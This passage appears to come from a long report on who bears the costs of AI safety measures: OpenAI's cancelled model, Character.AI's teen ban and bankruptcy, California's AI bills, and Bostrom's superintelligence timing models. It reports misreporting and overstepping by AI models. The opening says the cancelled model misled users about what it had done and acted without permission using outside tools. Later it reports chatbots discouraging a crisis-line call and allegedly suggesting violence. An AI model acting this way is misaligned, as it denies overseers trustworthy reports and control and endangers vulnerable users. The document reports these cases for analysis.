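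OpenAI had gone further in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing long tasks without help. But it was more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done and to act without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

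OpenAI's customers lost a more capable model only briefly, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. They were also most exposed to the model's faults. A company that gave Astra a long task might have received a false report that the work was finished. By contrast, Mythos was dangerous mainly because a few users might attack other people, so everyone else who waited for it gave something up to protect strangers. For many OpenAI customers, the cancellation may have been a gain even without counting anyone else's safety. But users who check everything a model does might have preferred to have Astra in October and watch it closely.

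## Teenagers barred from companion chatbots

The chatbot company Character.AI closed its main service to users under 18 in November 2025 to try to protect them. Many of those teenagers wanted to keep chatting, and many of their parents were presumably glad they couldn't.

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users talk with artificial characters, often modelled on celebrities or fictional figures, or create their own. Such products are called companion chatbots because some people return to the same character every day, as they would to a friend.

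### The lawsuits before the ban

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and had caused her son's death, according to *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Other families also sued. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Texas case in which a chatbot allegedly suggested to a child that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

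No court decided whether the chatbots had caused Setzer's death. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's. Shortly after Garcia sued, Harrison Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism tested the platform, which the company called safe for users aged 13 and over, and found many characters devoted to suicide. One discouraged a reporter from contacting a crisis line. The tests showed that the safeguards could fail badly, but did not measure how many teenagers had encountered such characters.

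### Four weeks' notice

Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company said regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". These questions were about the conversations themselves, so a better filter would not have resolved them.

| Date | What happened |
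|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the ban and a two-hour daily limit that will shrink over the following weeks |
| 24 November 2025 | Phase-out begins in the United States, with other countries to follow |
| 25 November 2025 | Announced deadline; the company launches Stories as an alternative |
| Early 2026 | The company agrees to settle five lawsuits |
| October 2026 | It files for bankruptcy |
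| 2 December 2026 | It announces the winning bidders for its assets |

SiliconANGLE reported that the ban affected about 10% of 20 million users. If that figure relied on the ages users had given, the true share was probably higher. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned that users could easily enter a false date of birth. The ban therefore first affected teenagers who had given their real age, while those who had lied could keep chatting until the company detected them.

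Stories is interactive fiction in which the user chooses how the plot develops. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* described it as an effort to keep teenagers on the site. Teenagers could also still make images and reread their old chats, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*. A teenager who mainly enjoyed adventures with a favourite character might have found Stories a reasonable substitute, but it offered little to someone who wanted to talk about her day.

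The company went bankrupt soon afterward. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." According to court filings described in Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. Losing its teenage users may have hurt the company but was probably not the main reason it failed.

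OpenAI chose a milder restriction in August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens. This version avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Teenagers can still talk to it, but it is designed to make attachment less likely.

### What the teenagers lost

Character.AI said it made its decision after considering feedback from "regulators, safety experts, and parents". It did not mention feedback from teenagers. News coverage of the announcement relied largely on the company, lawyers and child-safety advocates, so there is much less testimony from teenagers who lost the service than from people who wanted to restrict it.

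Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, played down how attached users were. In an interview quoted by Futurism, he said a character was "very rarely" a true replacement for a human, and that the app made clear it offered role-play and entertainment. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the company had not addressed the effect of suddenly cutting off young users, "given the emotional dependencies that have been created". Both could be right about different users. A teenager who relied on a character every evening lost far more than one who treated the characters as a game. A clinician would also worry most about the teenager who relied on a character, so the case for the ban is strongest for the users it hurt most.

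The evidence that companion chatbots help is thin. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media for families, acknowledged that at least two studies suggested the chatbots might reduce loneliness, but said such claims rested on "shaky ground". It also warned that unhealthy attachments could interfere with human relationships, and it advises against anyone under 18 using companion chatbots.

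Surveys alone can't show whether companion chatbots help or harm. Even if users were lonelier than other teenagers, that could be because lonely teenagers are more likely to use chatbots. Suppose lonely teenagers score 8 out of 10 on a loneliness scale and everyone else scores 4. If only the lonely ones use a chatbot, and it lowers their score to 7, users will still score much higher than non-users in a survey, even though the chatbot has helped every one of them. The survey results would be the same if users had started at 4 and chatbots had raised their scores to 7 by taking the place of friends.

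The ban made it possible to test which is closer to the truth. Users who had just turned 18 kept open-ended chat, while users a few months younger lost it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a difference in their loneliness or sleep a few months later would have been fairly good evidence of chat's effects. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

### Adults mistaken for teenagers

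An age limit also burdens adults, because a company has to work out who is under 18. EMARKETER reported that Character.AI at first judged users' ages partly by the type of character they chose to talk to. The company could presumably have mistaken an adult who liked characters from a school drama for a teenager. OpenAI also predicts its users' ages, and warns that it may move someone from the adult version of ChatGPT to the teen version. That person then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company.

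Neither company appears to have published how often its predictions are wrong. Even a fairly accurate system could misjudge many adults, because most of the people it has to assess are adults. Teenagers who give their real age don't need a prediction, so the system matters mainly for accounts whose owners say they are adults. Suppose there are 18 million such accounts, teenagers own one million of them, and the system flags 80% of the teenagers and 5% of the adults.

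| | Teenagers claiming to be adults | Real adults |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000,000 | 17,000,000 |
| Flagged as under 18 | 800,000 | 850,000 |
| Not flagged | 200,000 | 16,150,000 |

More than half of the flagged accounts would belong to adults. Most could get their access back by proving their age, but some have no suitable document, and others won't want to attach their legal name to conversations about their marriage or health.

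Character.AI's bankruptcy gave people asked to upload identity documents another reason to hesitate. The company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". In November 2026, 42 attorneys general challenged its plan to auction the platform along with users' chat histories (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data. Character.AI replied in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that this was not a sale to a data buyer, and that the information was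 moving so that people could keep using their accounts. The attorneys general did not list identity documents among the data on offer, but the case shows how a company's promises about data can come into question when it fails.

Koh (2026) argues in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that governments should require age checks. In the example above, checking everyone would catch most of the 200,000 teenagers the system missed, but all 17 million adults, instead of 850,000, would have to provide documents or some other proof. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose opposes both age verification and blanket bans, preferring parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented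 harms.

### Whose judgement counts

A policy passes the Kaldor test if those who gain from it could compensate those who lose. The test measures gains and losses by people's own preferences, so if a teenager would want $2,000 to give up a chatbot character, her loss counts as $2,000, even if her doctor thinks she is better off without it.

Suppose a ban affects 100 teenagers. Ninety use the chatbot casually and would each want $50 to give it up. The other ten are deeply attached and would each want $2,000, so full compensation would cost $24,500. If their parents would pay an average of $300 per teenager for the ban, or $30,000 in total, the ban passes the test. The parents' concern counts because they have preferences too, but the clinician's opinion counts only if it changes what somebody would pay.

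Now suppose the ten attached teenagers become more dependent and want $5,000 each. Compensation would then cost $54,500, and the ban would fail. Making users more dependent on a product can therefore make it harder to ban. If even one of the teenagers would not give up her chatbot character for any amount of money, the ban would fail no matter how many deaths it prevented.

The Hicks test has the opposite problem, because it depends on what the teenagers could pay to stop the ban, and most have very little money. If each could raise $20, they would have $2,000 between them, far less than their parents would accept to give up the ban. Almost any restriction on children that their parents liked would pass the test.

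There is still a good case for relying on the teenagers' preferences. A 17-year-old who talks to a character about being gay, in a town where she feels she can tell nobody, knows something about the value of those conversations that neither her parents nor a clinician who has never met her knows. Giving outsiders the final say is also risky, because almost any restriction can then count as a benefit to the people it restricts. For example, Anthropic could tell biologists that they would do better science without Fable 5, and the biologists' objections would not matter.

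The case for letting others judge is stronger for children than for biologists. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should not restrict people for their own good, but he made an exception for children. A 13-year-old may not foresee what months of nightly conversations will do to her, and her wish to continue may be partly a result of those conversations. Parents and clinicians make mistakes, but a mistaken ban would deprive her of a few years of access, while a mistaken decision to leave her alone could, in rare cases, lead to her death.

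The economist John Harsanyi suggested a standard between these two, based on the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, rather than the preferences they show. This standard still relies on the teenager's own values but corrects for her mistakes about the chatbot. It is hard to find out what she would want, though. Researchers could ask 20-year-olds whether they were glad to have had a companion chatbot at 15, or glad to have lost one, but people often come to approve of whatever happened to them.

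A fixed age limit applies equally to a lonely 17-year-old and a 13-year-old in crisis, while parental controls let parents set different rules for each child. In 2025, Nolan reported that Meta was planning to let parents block its AI characters or see summaries of the topics their children discussed with AI. This would work well in families where the parents pay attention and the child trusts them. But a 17-year-old with a secret might be safer under a ban than using a chatbot whose topic summaries her parents could read.

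### Making up for a lost attachment

A teenager who lost a chatbot she talked to would probably get more from time with a counsellor, or from a club where she might make friends, than from money. Character.AI mainly offered Stories, which was closer to what the casual users had lost. The settlements were with families who said the chatbots had harmed their children, not with the teenagers who lost access.

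The company gave users 27 days' notice and set a daily limit meant to make the ending gradual. The initial two-hour limit changed nothing for someone who chatted for an hour a day, but took away more than half the time of someone who chatted for five. The notice gave attached users time to say goodbye and look for other companionship, which may have reduced their loss, but it did not provide a replacement. There seems to be no published follow-up on how they coped.

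The teenagers could still reread their old chats, but they may lose them under the sale announced in December 2026, because the buyer will not receive any under-18 accounts or the data attached to them. Excluding this data protects the teenagers' privacy, as the attorneys general had asked. The company expects to complete the sale around 31 December if the court approves it. Until then, users may still be able to download a copy of their chats.

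## AI safety laws and the developers who pay for them

Teenagers bore most of the loss when Character.AI chose to exclude them. Much of the cost of a safety law falls instead on developers, who can hire lawyers and lobbyists to fight it. California has tried twice to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models, and the fight over the first bill strongly influenced the second.

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in August 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Brookings calls the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems.

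### What changed between the two bills

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the text of the later law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100m | Annual revenue above $500m for the main duties |
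| Safety plan | Before training, with a way to shut the model down | Published framework |
| Release | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | $1m per violation |
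| Damages | The attorney general could sue for them | None |

SB 1047 would have let the state go to court over a model that was too dangerous to release. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks and penalises them for breaking their own rules. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 also required audits from 2030, but the final law left them out.

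The penalties shrank even more than the duties. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 allowed up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, and up to $300 million for a later one. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million regardless of what the model cost to train, so a fine matters least to the richest developers.

Developers above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold have lighter duties under SB 53. They must publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, although an employee of a smaller one can sue over retaliation.

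### The case against SB 1047

The bill's opponents included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. They argued that a law aimed at large companies would protect those companies from competition, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and safety staff over billions of dollars in sales, while a start-up has to pay for them out of its investors' money.

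Supporters replied that the bill didn't apply to start-ups. Their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, said that a model above the computing threshold would cost more than $100 million to train. This is a good answer, since a company that can spend that much on one model can probably afford a safety plan. But opponents had more reason to worry when they first organised. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that an early draft also covered models with similar capabilities that had used less computing power. That draft set no minimum training cost, so it could have reached smaller firms as training became cheaper.

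The argument about open-weight models was harder to answer. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a covered model, or modified copies of it, from causing a disaster. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company can't get the copies back. The bill also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to users, so a company that published its weights couldn't have protected itself with a licence.

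The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that developers can't foresee every use of their models. She also warned that people would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might have to shut it down. The bill's final text met the second objection by applying the shutdown duty only to copies the developer controlled. It partly met the first by excluding harms to which the model had not materially contributed. It also treated anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, as the responsible developer instead.

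That still left Meta guessing what a court would consider reasonable care for a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had used less than half the computing power needed to bring it under the bill, so the question wasn't yet urgent, but it would have become so within a generation or two of models.

The law could have cost start-ups money even though it didn't apply to them. Suppose 1,000 start-ups each save $100,000 a year by using a free open-weight model. If its developer stops publishing new versions because of the liability, the start-ups together lose up to $100 million a year. Exempting small developers wouldn't prevent this loss, because it comes from a large developer's decision.

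### Exemption as compensation

An exemption compensates small firms that would otherwise have to comply with the law by removing the cost of compliance rather than reimbursing it. If complying costs every developer $2 million a year, an exempt firm saves $2 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% |

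If complying costs a fixed amount *c* and only firms with revenue above *T* have to comply, no firm pays more than *c*/*T* of its revenue. Under SB 53's $500 million threshold, a $2 million compliance cost would be at most 0.4% of a firm's revenue. Real costs would rise somewhat with a company's size, but probably much more slowly than its revenue.

Exempting small developers leaves the public somewhat less safe. Suppose a law would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year if all five large developers and 20 small ones complied. If the small developers account for $3 million of that, exempting them saves $40 million in costs and allows $3 million of expected harm. If they account for $60 million, the exemption allows more expected harm than it saves in costs. California's legislators seem to have believed they were closer to the first case. They wrote in SB 53's findings that the law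 should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but also that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

Newsom said he vetoed SB 1047 because of which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley (2024). Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* reports that he thought the bill would over-regulate large models used in harmless settings and miss smaller models used in risky ones. Start-ups had complained that the bill burdened them too much, but if Newsom was right, it may have regulated some of them too little.

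Revenue is also an imperfect measure of which developers need relief. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion and sold nothing could have faced all of SB 1047's duties, but it has only the lighter ones under SB 53. A subsidiary of a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by having little revenue of its own, because SB 53 also counts its affiliates' revenue.

Both bills also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster to help smaller developers and academics. SB 53 only sets up a group to plan the cluster, and only if the legislature provides the money. None of the group's 14 seats is reserved for a start-up.

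### What compliance might cost

California's fiscal committees estimate a bill's cost to the state, which is a poor guide to its cost to developers. The nearest official figure comes from a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024, also for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department estimated that the rule would affect no more than 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. At $200 an hour, that would be $1 million a year, or about $67,000 for each of 15 companies. The department assumed that companies would only have to answer questions about their models. Testing the models and securing them against theft would cost far more, although the largest developers already did much of that work.

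European estimates are higher because the European Union's AI Act requires more than reporting. A study for the European Commission (Renda et al., 2021) put the cost of a quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Act, used such figures to argue that a firm with €10 million in sales could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. Renda and two co-authors objected that many firms already had such a system and would only need to adapt it. The size of the loss depends on the starting point it is measured from, as it does for the blocked biologists.

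The EU gives small firms discounts instead of exempting them as California does. Many of the Act's duties depend on how a system is used, so even a five-person firm that sells software for sorting job applications has to comply. Fines for most breaches are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A firm with €2 million in turnover therefore risks at most €60,000 for such a breach. Small firms can also use simpler paperwork, pay lower assessment fees, and get priority access to schemes in which regulators help them test their products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending some of this relief to somewhat larger firms. Lower fines do little for a firm that intends to obey the law, however, because its main cost is the work of complying.

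### Whether large laboratories write the rules

Critics have long suspected that large laboratories support safety laws to burden smaller rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators and blamed it for state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, offers little evidence for this charge, because it exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements.

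SB 53 better fits a different complaint, that large laboratories get rules that require little of them. According to its findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Constantin reports that Amodei included Anthropic's role in the law among the nine decisions he said had hurt the company commercially. Supporting the bill may have lost Anthropic goodwill in Washington, but complying with it probably cost little, because the company was already publishing such a framework.

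The complaint intensified in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that procedure because it had lost Fable 5 to a government order in June without a hearing.

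The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, probably including much of SB 53. Five days after the leak, Amodei listed that law among the company's sacrifices.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House. Hashim saw the draft as a case of Anthropic's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". The draft set no standards for the outside evaluators, and laboratories could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

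Anthropic at first defended the draft's substance. A spokesperson said that the draft reflected proposals the company had promoted openly since June, and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), he added that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. Mowshowitz replied that even an opening offer shows legislators what a company would accept. But Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

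In December, Amodei also admitted that the clause on state laws was too broad and that the company should not have made the draft look like a finished bill, according to a Chinese news report on his post, 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter rules, and said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed. Outsiders can check whether the next text the company supports does this.

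### New York and the attempts to override state laws

New York has amended its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. As passed, the act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An amendment replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

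The industry's larger aim has been a federal law that overrides state ones, known as pre-emption. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were trying again (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, and has contested each attempt since then (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

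Supporters of pre-emption say that a small firm can't keep up with 50 different laws. This is a fair point about some state laws, such as the many bills on chatbots and children, but a weak one about SB 53 and the RAISE Act. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that firms that only use other developers' models, or build products on them, fall outside New York's definition of a frontier developer. Large developers therefore have the most to gain from a single national law on frontier safety.

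### What the campaign money bought

Much of the money to fight state laws came from people who were not small developers either. In August 2025, opponents launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started with around $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in 2026.

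More than a quarter of that went to one primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents did not gain an ally in that seat. The result may still have frightened other legislators, which was probably part of the purpose.

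The AI groups then became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the cryptocurrency and AI industries spent on competitive races supported candidates who lost.

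This doesn't show that voters wanted stricter safety laws. Democrats did well nationally, and most of the Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Many voters were also angry about data centres, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures that day.

The opponents have had more success changing bills than influencing who gets elected. They got a veto of SB 1047 and much lower penalties in New York, though it is hard to tell how much their lobbying contributed. They have not got federal pre-emption. A bipartisan House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but Congress had not acted by the autumn. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to survive the election, but thinks the new Congress could add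 a federal standard and tougher oversight. Large developers might then have to comply with both state and federal rules.

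## People who are old or ill and a slower pace of AI

Slowing AI down could delay cures, and some people who are old or ill could die before those cures arrive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father had died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. He still asked AI companies to slow down.

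The people who would lose from slower AI progress are harder to identify than biologists blocked by AI safeguards. An 85-year-old woman with heart failure clearly has little time to wait, but if she dies, nobody will know whether she would have lived had AI advanced a year sooner.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case against waiting long in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill her at once, but the disease will kill her if she refuses it, and waiting for a better surgeon helps only if she lives long enough to have the operation. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics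 often use, because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, their yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

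(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure shows the weakness of relying on averages, since a launch with a 96% risk of killing everybody would still raise life expectancy. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would risk immediate death on a coin toss to double their remaining years. His later models give less weight to extra years in an already long life, which makes waiting somewhat more attractive.

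The choice is also about when to launch, since developers can use the time to make AI safer. If *p* is the risk of a launch today and safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year, Bostrom finds that the best delay is

ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] / *r*

where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these delays:

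| Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

A long delay makes sense only when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, developers soon finish most of the work. For most of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best delay is under ten years. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because he thinks a pause is most useful once developers have a system they could launch and can test that system directly.

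Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore move faster. One objection is that someone who dies at 85 has already had a full life. Bostrom suspects that people find this convincing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a 1998 study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

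### A break-even for one person

The conflict between young and old is easier to see with one person and a delay of one year. Let *p* again be the risk that a launch today kills everyone, *m* the chance that the person dies of something else during the year, and *d* the amount the delay lowers that risk of a fatal launch. Assume that a successful launch would cure whatever was going to kill her, and that she only wants the best chance of being alive afterwards.

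If the launch goes ahead now, her chance is 1 − *p*. If it comes a year later, she has to survive the year and then a safer launch, so delay is better for her if

(1 − *m*)(1 − *p* + *d*) > 1 − *p*

which rearranges to

*d* > *m*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)

The table shows how large *d* has to be, in percentage points. The yearly risks of death are rough figures for Americans.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Cut needed if *p* = 10% | Cut needed if *p* = 50% |
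|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 65 | 1.5% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 5% | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 90 | 15% | 15.9 | 8.8 |

People can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still rationally disagree about slowing it down. If a year's delay would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, it would be good for the 25-year-old and the 65-year-old but bad for the 80-year-old. The 90-year-old would be worse off even if the delay removed the risk entirely. A year's delay can help someone only if *p* is greater than *m*, so a patient with a 50% chance of dying this year should want an immediate launch unless the launch is more likely than not to kill everyone.

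For the average person, the answer depends on how we calculate *m*. Bostrom uses 2.5%, because people have about 40 years left. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks this is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75%, and Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives nearly the same rate. For a short delay, Carlsmith is right. At *p* = 10%, using his figure lowers the break-even from 2.3 points to 0.7. For a delay of decades, 2.5% may be closer, because everyone now alive will get older.

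Not everyone of Bostrom's generation wants to hurry. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls the position that Bostrom's paper supports "abhorrent" and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. The yearly risk of death at 58 is around 1% or less, so he could oppose a fast launch purely out of self-interest if he thought a year's delay would make AI even slightly safer.

The formula leaves out most of what people care about besides their own survival. A grandmother may want AI to be developed slowly for her grandchildren's sake, although Bostrom points out that they may want it developed faster for hers. Someone in constant pain might accept a lower chance of survival to get a cure sooner. Carlsmith also notes that if Bostrom's model described what people really want, they would be obsessed with staying alive until superintelligence arrives. Few people are, and he doubts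 that the rest are making a mistake.

### If the cures come late or not at all

Safe AI might not cure the person in question. Let *c* be the chance that it does, *V* the number of years she would then live, and *L* the number she would live without a cure. If no cure is coming, a delay costs her nothing, because she would have died at the same time anyway, but it still lowers her risk of dying in a catastrophe. To allow for this, multiply the break-even by

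*cV* / (*cV* + (1 − *c*)*L*)

An 80-year-old might expect to live eight more years, or 28 with a cure. For her, a 50% chance of a cure lowers the break-even from 4.7 points to 3.7. If a cure would give her 1,400 years, the same doubt barely changes the break-even, because even a 50% chance of living that long outweighs her remaining eight years. Whether scepticism about medical AI supports a slowdown therefore depends partly on how much life the cures would add.

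Cures might also reach patients slowly. Bostrom assumes that death rates drop as soon as a launch succeeds, though he expects medicines from slightly weaker AI to need long clinical trials and then more time to spread worldwide. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect it to match human researchers soon but to change the physical world slowly.

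A long lag between launch and cures changes who loses from a delay. Suppose that a launch in 2030 would bring cures to patients in 2040, and that delaying it by a year would push the cures back to 2041. The people who lose are those who would die between 2040 and 2041 without the cures. Most of them are around 70 now, and many feel perfectly well. A woman who is 90 now will almost certainly die before 2040 either way, and so gain nothing from an early launch. She should favour waiting, because an early launch could lead to a catastrophe that takes the few years she has left.

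### Whether waiting makes AI safer

This section has so far assumed that delay lowers the risk, but *d* could be zero or negative. Bostrom lists many ways for a pause to backfire. Work might move to military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden and more dangerous jump when it ends. A pause that comes too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to try again later.

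Carlsmith shares many of these worries. He worries most that a worldwide pause would need an enforcer with dangerous amounts of power, and also fears that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian states. He thinks controls on chips might sustain a pause for a few years, but probably not decades, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years.

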